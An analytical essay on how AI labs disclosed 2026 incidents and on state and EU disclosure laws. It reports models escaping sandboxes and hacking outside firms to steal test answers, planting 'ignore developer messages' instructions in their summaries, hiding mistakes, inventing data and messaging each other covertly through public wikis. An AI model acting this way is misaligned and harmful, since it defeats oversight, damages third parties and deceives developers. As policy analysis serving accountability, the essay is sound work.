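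### How the Hugging Face attack became public

The events of 2026 are a better test, because several companies had similar incidents within a few months and handled them differently.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models worked in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. They found a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched programming packages for them, and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test.

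Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, described an attack by an autonomous AI agent system and said the company did not know which model was behind it. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, hired outside forensic specialists and contacted law enforcement.

OpenAI (2026) named its own models on July 21 and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not say when. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that a security alert on July 19 had led the company to investigate, and that the next day it had connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore noticed the activity three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack, and went public a day after making the connection.

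A one-day delay is short, but OpenAI had little choice. The victim had detailed logs and the police were involved, so there was a good chance that someone would trace the attack. OpenAI's decision is therefore weak evidence of what it would do about an incident that outsiders were unlikely to discover.

OpenAI also disclosed that in late May one of its internal teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant those observations were. They rebuilt the affected software, and the hacking tests resumed. Developers sometimes fail to disclose a problem because nobody with the authority to publish understands it. Until somebody does, penalties and rewards for disclosure cannot affect what the company publishes about it.

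### Confession or publicity?

OpenAI's announcement drew almost every kind of distrust that the charge describes. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, called the announcement both an alarming admission and a subtle brag. They quoted security researcher Jake Williams, who suspected that OpenAI's controls had failed and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again.

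Others treated the announcement as advertising. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Marcus Hutchins, a well-known security expert, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, thought the story was suspiciously tidy because it let OpenAI show off a frightening ability while appearing responsible, and let Hugging Face promote openness.

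Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the idea of a marketing stunt ridiculous. OpenAI had lost control of its models, which had hacked one of its partners, and it had not noticed for days. The author disclosed having a fiancé at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, but the argument is sound because Hugging Face reported a real break-in before it knew who was responsible. Ceylan's milder point still holds, because a company can have a real accident and still describe it in flattering terms.

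Hutchins and Ceylan mostly discounted OpenAI's account of itself. Hutchins also called the company reckless for removing safeguards and failing to watch its models closely. A company that reads such comments might conclude it will get no credit for honesty. But the most specific demands were for more information. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted far more detail, and that OpenAI co-founder John Schulman wanted a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, posted a list of 13 points to investigate.

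OpenAI responded by gradually publishing more. On July 28 it added seven bullet points to its statement, and Hugging Face published a 23-page report (Fortune, 2026). In one of the bullet points, OpenAI admitted for the first time that the models had used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts during other tests. In early August OpenAI staff presented a timeline at Black Hat, a security conference. On August 26 the company published a full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation.

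Each new disclosure also gave critics more to use. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) cited the July 28 admission in a letter to OpenAI three days later and raised questions about how the company secures and monitors its tests. OpenAI could have stopped disclosing at that point and cited legal advice, but it still published the technical report.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found that Claude had broken into three outside organizations, in incidents going back to April. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, Anthropic urged other labs to conduct similar reviews. Irregular, the contractor that hosted the tests, had left the internet connected by mistake, and Anthropic had told Claude that everything was a simulation.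 In the worst incident, Claude uploaded malware to a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it before automated scanning led to its removal.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for a while. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the three targets had noticed the break-ins before that week. Anthropic told the targets on a Monday and the public that Thursday. This is the clearest case in the record of a developer volunteering a serious failure that nobody else had found. Another developer's disclosure prompted it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if blanket skepticism discouraged disclosure.

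The timing also made the admission less damaging to Anthropic. The public had just learned of a bigger attack by a more persistent model, and Anthropic could blame a misunderstanding with a contractor. A company may be more willing to admit an incident after another company has admitted one.

Meta was the next developer to disclose an incident, but only after The Information, a technology news site, reported that a Meta model had hacked another company. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the report on August 5. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed Meta's incident, like Anthropic's, to a configuration error. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague".

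Google waited longest to disclose. In May, its Gemini model broke into three companies during a test that Irregular ran. Google knew by July, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own incidents, but said nothing until the Wall Street Journal asked about it in September. According to programmer Simon Willison's running log of these incidents, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026), Google said the hacks did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time as soon as it identified the company as real.

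| Developer | Outside targets first disclosed | When the developer knew | How the public learned | Formal EU investigation, as reported by December 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July 20 | The victim reported an attack, and OpenAI named its models five days later | In preparation |
| Anthropic | Three organizations | Late July | Anthropic announced it | In preparation |
| Meta | One company | Not public | The Information reported it, and Meta confirmed it | None reported |
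| Google | Three companies | July | The Wall Street Journal asked, and Google confirmed it | None reported |

Anthropic's and Google's cases are the most similar. Both involved three outside targets and the same contractor, and both companies learned of the problem in July. Anthropic told the public within days and may now face a formal investigation. Google said nothing publicly for at least seven weeks, and the main reported consequence was some embarrassing coverage. A lawyer advising another lab with an undisclosed problem could reasonably cite these cases as a reason to wait.

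But the incidents differed in severity. Claude stole data in one case and planted malware in another, while Gemini, if Google's account is right, withdrew each time. Regulators would have reason to treat Anthropic more harshly even if both companies had disclosed on the same day. They also had less time to open an investigation into Google, because its case became public seven weeks after Anthropic's.

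Some of the damage fell on all the labs, including those that had not disclosed incidents. An industry analyst told Fortune (2026) that trust in frontier models had eroded, and predicted that the companies would lose business as a direct result. If customers turn against all the labs, no lab can avoid the loss by hiding its own incidents, so the loss gives labs no reason to hide them.

### The six incidents nobody had asked about

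On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). An unreleased model had inserted instructions into its own working summaries, including directions to ignore messages from developers, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. Another model searched public code for exposed access keys, failed to get the earnings figures it needed, and made them up. In other cases, models uploaded files to public websites without permission or passed each other answers across training runs that were supposed to be separate.

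Outsiders would have struggled to discover most of this. Nobody outside a lab can see how a model summarizes its own work during training. OpenAI had been attacked for two months over its earlier admissions, and if that had taught the company to keep quiet, it would not have made these.

OpenAI also now lets any employee flag suspected misbehavior for its safety and alignment teams to review. It promises to report a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Employees who argue for disclosing an incident and are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI says the process favors transparency even when an incident's importance is uncertain. Google applied nearly the opposite rule when it decided that its harmless hacks did not need reporting.

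The deadlines are weakest for the cases in which outsiders have the most at stake. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, go on a slower track, and security or legal obligations can delay the details. The Hugging Face attack would have been such a case. OpenAI also decides which track each case goes on.

OpenAI also had not told the public everything. By September 11, four outside researchers had found that its agents had spent weeks trading thousands of messages through public wikis. Three of the four soon reported an undisclosed attack in May on RubyGems, a library of software for the Ruby programming language. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, looked for similar activity and found that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis and had tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool. OpenAI may not have known about all of these in July, but readers who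 had doubted that its early statements were complete were right, which is a good reason to give such statements less weight.

Anthropic also kept disclosing. On October 9 it published an account of more misbehavior by its agents without naming the websites involved. The New York Times then learned from two sources that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form. It is not clear that criticism had made Anthropic's disclosures vaguer, as penalties seem to do in other industries. Anthropic had also declined to name its targets in July, and companies often protect a victim's identity.

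### The inquiries in Europe

The European Commission has gone further than any other authority described here. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on July 31. Two days later the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover developers of general-purpose models.

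Reports differ on what happened next. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to August 24. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. The Commission did not tell Euractiv which companies they were (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks, and later coverage places the requests to those two companies in October.

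The October reports may describe either a second, narrower set of requests or the August ones. If the only requests went to more than 30 companies, they were hardly a punishment for candor, because companies that had admitted nothing received them too. The requests look more like a punishment for coming forward if the Commission singled out OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office sent the requests after finding the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Commission's complaint was that the documents contained too little, though critics of skepticism could cite the requests as an example of openness earning a developer only further demands. The complaint is like the pressure from Lyon and Maxwell's activist, which drives some companies to disclose everything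 and others to say nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer say nothing, since the incidents were public and the Commission was asking about them.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. A spokesperson said that so far it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. It wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organizations in the EU. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, noted that lawyers dispute whether the law covers models still in testing, so the investigations may end without penalties.

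A European Commission official told reporters on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both privately informed the Commission of the incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If that is right, the Commission did not need the public announcements to learn about the incidents, and a company that had told only the regulator would have faced the same questions. The private reports might have harmed the companies. But a lab that has already told the Commission about an incident has little reason to hide it from the public for fear of European fines.

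### Why the companies disclosed more

Several things changed in the summer of 2026, and each gives a different explanation for the increase in disclosure.

Outside detection explains the first disclosures. Hugging Face forced OpenAI to disclose, and reporters forced Meta and Google to. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) credited OpenAI and Anthropic for coming forward, but wrote that the public knew about the hacks only because the companies chose to tell it. That is true of Anthropic, but Hugging Face had already reported the break-in that OpenAI later explained, and The Information broke the Meta story. Freedman runs an organization that supports a bill for independent verification of AI labs, and the argument for the bill is simpler if outsiders cannot detect anything. Outside detection does not easily explain why OpenAI disclosed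 what its models had written in their own summaries.

The new European powers could plausibly explain the timing of Anthropic's announcement, which came three days before they took effect. The timing doesn't show that the law required any of these reports. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, described the September disclosures as voluntary and hoped that they would inform future standards and regulations. A company that expects regulation has a good reason to show legislators a form of it that the company would accept.

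Public relations probably affected how the companies disclosed. By September, outsiders were finding OpenAI's incidents faster than the company was announcing them. Publishing six at once, along with a new policy, let OpenAI look like a reformer in a single day's news. The disclosures would then be self-interested but still informative. The motive would matter more if OpenAI had chosen six mild incidents and withheld worse ones, which readers cannot check.

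Competition seems to have discouraged disclosure in 2025, when companies hurried to release models, but may have encouraged it in 2026. The analyst who spoke to Fortune said that security was becoming more important to businesses choosing a technology partner. A lab that has searched its records and published the results can point out to customers that its rivals haven't. Anthropic publicly called on other labs to conduct and publish similar searches.

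The companies had a security reason to share some technical facts, because the software's maker could not repair the flaw without knowing about it, and the victims had to change their passwords. That reason does not explain the report about invented earnings data, which defenders did not need.

Detection and the prospect of regulation best explain why these companies said anything, and pressure for more detail best explains how much OpenAI eventually said. All three gave companies more to lose by staying silent. None required readers to become more trusting, and there is little sign that readers did. Disclosure increased while people were accusing OpenAI of staging a publicity stunt.

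Four companies over two years are too few to establish whether blanket skepticism discourages disclosure. Their record does refute the claim that a developer punished for candor will always stop disclosing, because two of them were punished and continued. It doesn't show whether they would have disclosed more if the response had been kinder. It also leaves out any company that kept its incidents secret. Google's three break-ins would be missing from the table if a newspaper had not asked about them, and nobody outside the labs knows how many other incidents are missing because nobody asked.

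OpenAI's reporting deadlines may eventually provide a better test. If the Commission opens its investigation, outsiders can compare the dates of later incidents with the dates OpenAI reports them. An increase in cases on the slow track, or a sudden drop in cases overall, would suggest that the company had become more careful about what it admits.

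## Compelling disclosure by law

OpenAI set its own deadlines for reporting incidents and can drop them at any time. Defenders of skepticism prefer a legal duty, which binds a developer however readers treat its reports. If the law requires a safety report, readers can discount it as much as the evidence warrants without worrying that the next one will not appear. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*, Steve Wimmer, an adviser to the Transparency Coalition, said that the state's bill "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". The laws passed so far only partly achieve this. Developers must publish more than before, but outsiders can still verify little of it, and reports of serious incidents go to officials in confidence.

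### How a duty changes the choice

Without a law, a developer publishes when *dB* + *S* is greater than *P*, where *dB* is the good news that readers credit and *P* and *S* are the penalties on disclosure and on silence. A legal duty adds to the cost of silence. If *F* is the fine and *q* is the chance that the authorities catch a developer that stays silent, it publishes when

*dB* + *S* + *qF* > *P*.

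The lab in the earlier example would gain 10 from its good news if readers believed all of it, and it loses 4 by publishing. Suppose its readers are blanket skeptics who credit nothing it publishes and don't hold silence against it. If the fine for staying silent is 10 and the chance of detection is 50 percent, the expected fine is 5, which is more than the lab loses by publishing, so it publishes. If the chance is only 20 percent, the expected fine is 2, and the lab stays silent unless readers credit more than a fifth of its good news. A well-enforced duty to disclose therefore makes trust unnecessary, but under a weakly enforced one, a developer's choice can still depend on its readers.

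Many companies obey laws that they could profitably break, so a company may disclose a report even when the fine for hiding it is less than what it would gain. A company caught hiding a report also faces legal fees and bad press.

A legal duty to disclose can also reduce the penalty for disclosure, because competitors have to publish too. Manheim's imaginary carmaker looked unsafe because it was the only one counting its injuries. If every carmaker had to count them, buyers could compare the numbers, and the carmaker with the lowest numbers would gain from publishing. Under such a duty, the hospital that rejected Alder over its deleted files could not have chosen a rival that published nothing.

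The laws may even give readers a reason to trust developers a little more. All three state laws forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their advanced models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Grossman and Milgrom assumed that a seller could withhold facts but not lie. A ban on lying brings AI slightly closer to that condition, though it does not prevent honest mistakes or weak tests.

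A ban on misleading statements can also make companies' disclosures vaguer, as shareholder lawsuits seem to have done. The states have limited this danger by leaving enforcement to their attorneys general, so investors cannot sue under these laws.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review. It applies to companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the archived copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

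A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

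Developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they release each new frontier model. The report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information is enough. Google's delay in publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro card would now be illegal if the model was large enough and the release counted as deployment. Because the law defines frontier models by computing power, OpenAI could not excuse a missing card by deciding for itself that a model isn't frontier, as it did with GPT-4.1. But outsiders often don't know how much computing power a developer used, and a company that reached the frontier with less would escape these duties altogether.

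The transparency report covers much less than the long cards Anthropic publishes. It does not have to discuss a model's welfare, ordinary harmful requests or, probably, a staged blackmail test. Readers who want to know about these topics still depend on what developers volunteer.

Other information goes only to the state. The developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large developer must also send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. The governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes a portal for these reports in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. California exempts both kinds of report from its public records law.

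New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026. The law now requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a shorter deadline than California's. IRMI, an insurance publisher, reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

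Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It is the third state law built on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is a yearly independent audit, which no other state had required, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The audit covers compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls, but the auditor does not have to test a model.

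The European Union's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. Article 55 requires the developers of such models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Developers may sign a more detailed code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office a full safety report on each model, and publish a summary only if publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to the company.

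| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 2027 | Starts January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Published | Framework, report on each new model | Framework, report on each new model | Framework, report on each new model, redacted audit | Summary of training data; some safety summaries under the code |
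| For authorities only | Incidents, internal-use summaries | Incidents, internal-use summaries | Incidents, internal-use summaries | Incidents, technical documents, full safety reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

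The state fines are small for the companies they cover. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of that revenue, while the European maximum would be $300 million. New York's original bill allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. In all three states, the fines for missing or misleading reports apply only to large developers. Smaller companies with frontier models must also report incidents, but these provisions set no fine for failing to do so.

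Federal action could also weaken the state laws. IAPP described a White House executive order that sought to limit state AI laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### Did the state laws cover the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox and broke into another company. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the attack with the states' definition of an incident. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it, even though most people would expect an incident law to cover such an event.

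The three states define a critical safety incident identically. It must be one of the following:

1. someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

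The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth could apply. Arnold and Llerena divided it into three conditions, all of which an incident must meet.

They thought the models may have used deception, since they bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the models may instead have used every available means without hiding anything, and public reports at the time did not settle which was true. The law does not define deception, and the concept is hard to apply to a machine if deception depends on intent.

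OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill on set tasks. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had planned for an attack on a real company, so the attack arguably happened outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". A company could object that a hacking test with the usual safeguards switched off is designed to elicit very similar behavior.

The condition about catastrophic risk would be the hardest for the attack to meet. Arnold and Llerena argued that hacking ability increases the possible consequences of a model's actions, but so do most improvements in AI, and the incident's small damage fell far short of mass casualties. A reasonable reply is that the law itself lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, so a model that did both at once is some evidence that the risk has grown. But a prosecutor would have to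 win both this argument and the one about deception against a company with good lawyers.

Arnold and Llerena's broader complaint is that the definition depends on facts, such as whether a model deceived its developer or whether the danger has increased, that officials often can't determine until they have the details a report is meant to provide. They suggest requiring reports of events likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. The narrower definition could then apply to more burdensome disclosures. They would also let regulators adjust the rules as they learn which events matter, and investigate when a report leaves too much out.

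Even if the definition had covered the attack, the public would have learned little from the report. California requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI named its models about two weeks before a California report would have been due, and its first announcement already contained more than the law would have required. The report would also have been confidential. California will publish only anonymized totals and summaries, and Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on January 1, 2027.

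Confidential reports might not reach the officials best able to use them. California and Illinois expressly allow their agencies to pass incident reports to the federal government, but those clauses do not mention the summaries of internal use. New York's clause covers both. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because a state emergency agency has less expertise in national security than the federal government, and surprises are most likely to appear first in unreleased models.

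On the same reading, the states' definition probably didn't cover most of the other incidents of 2026. Anthropic had told Claude that its targets were simulated, so it would be hard to argue that Claude deceived Anthropic by attacking them. GPT-5.6 Sol did try to conceal mistakes from OpenAI during training, but inventing historical data doesn't obviously increase the risk of catastrophe. If this reading is right, state law left nearly all of that year's disclosures to the companies' discretion, and the critics' worry about incentives fully applies to them. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a mostly voluntary system, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. The different treatment of Anthropic and Google after their break-ins fits that warning.

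The European definition may be a better match, since the code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and lawyers disagree about whether that covers a test that has real-world effects. The AI Office has begun requesting information anyway. Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the first requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

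### When a duty to report discourages testing

A developer can report only what it knows. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell built a mathematical model of companies that can choose whether to investigate the risks of their products. In their model, mandatory disclosure is better for information companies already have, because it is useful to customers. But companies investigate more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet if the results are bad. Customers and companies together can therefore be better off without mandatory disclosure.

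Suppose each lab thinks its model is equally likely to be a 4 or a 2 on the five-grade scale, and can find out by running tests that cost the equivalent of 0.3 of a grade. Outsiders cannot see whether a lab has tested.

1. Disclosure is voluntary at first. If no lab tested, readers would rate every silent lab 3. A lab that tested could publish a 4 or hide a 2 and still be rated 3. That averages 3.5, or 3.2 after the cost, so testing pays.
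2. Other labs do the same. Readers realize that a silent lab has probably found a 2, and rate it accordingly. A lab that skips the tests now gets 2. A lab that tests gets a 4 half the time and a 2 half the time, which leaves it with 2.7 on average, so testing still pays.
3. Now a law requires labs to publish whatever they find, and all of them obey. A silent lab can no longer be hiding a 2, so readers conclude that it has not tested and rate it 3. Testing still leaves a lab with only 2.7, so every lab stops.

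The duty makes silence look acceptable, so readers in this example learn nothing, even though nobody has broken the law. If disclosure were voluntary, they would learn every model's grade.

Polinsky and Shavell also found that the two rules are equivalent under strict liability, which makes a company pay for all the harm its product causes. Customers who will be fully compensated have no reason to care how risky the product is, so companies neither gain nor lose by revealing the risk. Like Grossman's warranties, strict liability offers little help with the most serious risks of AI.

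The example exaggerates the danger for the leading labs, which also need to test their models in order to sell and improve them. The objection is stronger for optional searches, such as the review of old test runs in which Anthropic found its three break-ins. If the law had required Anthropic to disclose whatever it found but had not required the search, a cautious lawyer might have advised against looking.

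The usual reply is that the law must also require testing. In the example, any fine above 0.3 for skipping the tests would make testing worthwhile again, and readers would learn every grade. Arnold and Llerena make the same point about AI. If a company must report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and the assessment has no required minimum, the company has an incentive to do it badly or not at all.

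Of the four laws, only the EU's directly requires tests. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with standardized methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

The three American state laws require testing only indirectly. A large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses dangerous abilities, and faces a fine if it does not follow the framework. But none of the laws sets a minimum number of tests or a standard for judging them, so a developer can meet its obligations by promising very little. It can also weaken its promises later if it publishes a justification. This is a weakness, given that Stelling and colleagues gave even the best existing framework only just over a third of the possible score. The Illinois audit can show that a company has broken its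 promises, but it does not require the company to make stronger ones.

The rule on internal use is particularly close to the case Polinsky and Shavell describe. All three states require a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from a developer's use of its own models. A developer that has done no assessment has nothing to summarize, although it might be violating its own framework. The quarterly schedule does have one advantage. Arnold and Llerena note that METR and similar groups prefer regular reports to reports tied to a release, because a company preparing to launch a model has a reason to rush its assessment.

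### Trade secrets and other redactions

A developer whose tests find something bad may still be able to redact it. All three state laws allow redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must explain what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years.

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, examined the bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan before they were final. Almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it confidential and its secrecy has commercial value. Hattingh lists training data, research ideas, and knowledge of what does not work. The fact that a lab has achieved a certain ability could also qualify, as could a new safety test that competitors could copy once they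 knew the basic idea. A developer might then lawfully remove the whole description of the test.

Companies also have a reason to claim trade secret protection for more information than the law covers. Often nobody knows whether something is a trade secret until a court decides, and until then a company can treat a doubtful claim as valid. It could therefore withhold embarrassing results along with real secrets.

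Hattingh proposed barring companies from withholding trade secrets that the public needs in order to understand a catastrophic risk, and giving the state a procedure for checking and contesting redactions. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge trade secret claims, and members of the public can ask it to do so.

The enacted state laws contain no such public-interest exception and set out no procedure for contesting redactions. Hattingh found that the earlier New York bill let officials request the full documents, but the publication rules in the rewritten act do not include that right. Illinois gives its auditors the unredacted documents, but the clause that gives officials access to the audit report still permits redactions. An attorney general could probably sue over an unjustified redaction, on the ground that the developer had not published a compliant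 document, but would first need some idea of what had been redacted.

Legislators may also find it harder to tighten these rules later. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the government could not publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but could publish data submitted after the promise had ended. Hattingh worries that generous exemptions now will lead AI companies to expect secrecy, and that courts will then protect that expectation.

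Redactions are still better for readers than ordinary omissions, because most readers never notice an omission. A redaction with an explanation beside it lets them see that something was withheld and be suspicious of it, though their suspicion will sometimes be unfair to a lab protecting a valuable method.

### Boilerplate in securities filings

Developers can also obey a disclosure law in language so general that readers learn nothing. US public companies, for example, must describe important risks to investors. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies, found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4 percent in 2020 to more than 43 percent in 2024. But many of the passages were generic or gave few details about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

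Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether companies also told investors about things that had gone wrong. They took 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, and matched them to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

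| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related legal consequence, but not the incident itself | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases, and matched just one of them in the rest. The few incidents that companies disclosed in substance tended to have large financial effects or formal legal consequences. Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving car business, Cruise. Severe incidents were not clearly more likely to be disclosed than minor ones, although seven disclosures are too few to rule out a difference.

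The searches probably did not miss much. Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings in full for 40 of the incidents without a substantive disclosure, and found nothing the keyword searches had missed.

The 1.3 percent does not measure how often companies broke the law, because securities law requires them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's embarrassing answer may not matter to the shareholders of a company as large as Alphabet. Companies may also have discussed incidents on their websites or in calls with investors, which the study did not search. The sample excludes private companies, and Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of it. The incidents were also already in a public database, so the companies were not keeping them entirely secret.

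The study does show that a general duty to disclose risks can reveal little about particular events. A company can warn every year that its AI might cause harm, and the warning will be equally true before and after the harm occurs. The state AI laws require more specific disclosures, including results for each new model and a separate report for each critical incident, but they let the developer write its own summaries. A sentence like Alder's, that the model "occasionally takes actions beyond the user's request", would be hard to prosecute as false.

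### Who notices an incident, and who classifies it

The incident laws depend on a developer to notice an event and recognize it as reportable. California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", so a company that is still deciding what an event means can argue that it has not yet discovered an incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour deadline can begin once the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

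In May, for example, one team at OpenAI saw warning signs, but the company's leaders did not at first know how significant they were. If what the team saw had met the definition of an incident, the company could have told California that it discovered the incident only when somebody in charge understood it. New York's wording would make that defense harder, though lawyers could still dispute whether a company knows what one of its teams knows. A developer that does not monitor its models would learn no such facts, so neither state's deadline would begin.

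All three laws provide for reports from members of the public as well as from developers, so Hugging Face could have reported the attack to California once it knew whose models were responsible. California officials must review a developer's report but are not required to review one from the public.

Employees are better placed than outsiders to notice an incident that their company has overlooked or played down. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, provide monthly updates on any investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.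 An engineer who maintains the software that agents use to fetch programming packages might see the first signs of an escape but not have that responsibility, and would then have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws.

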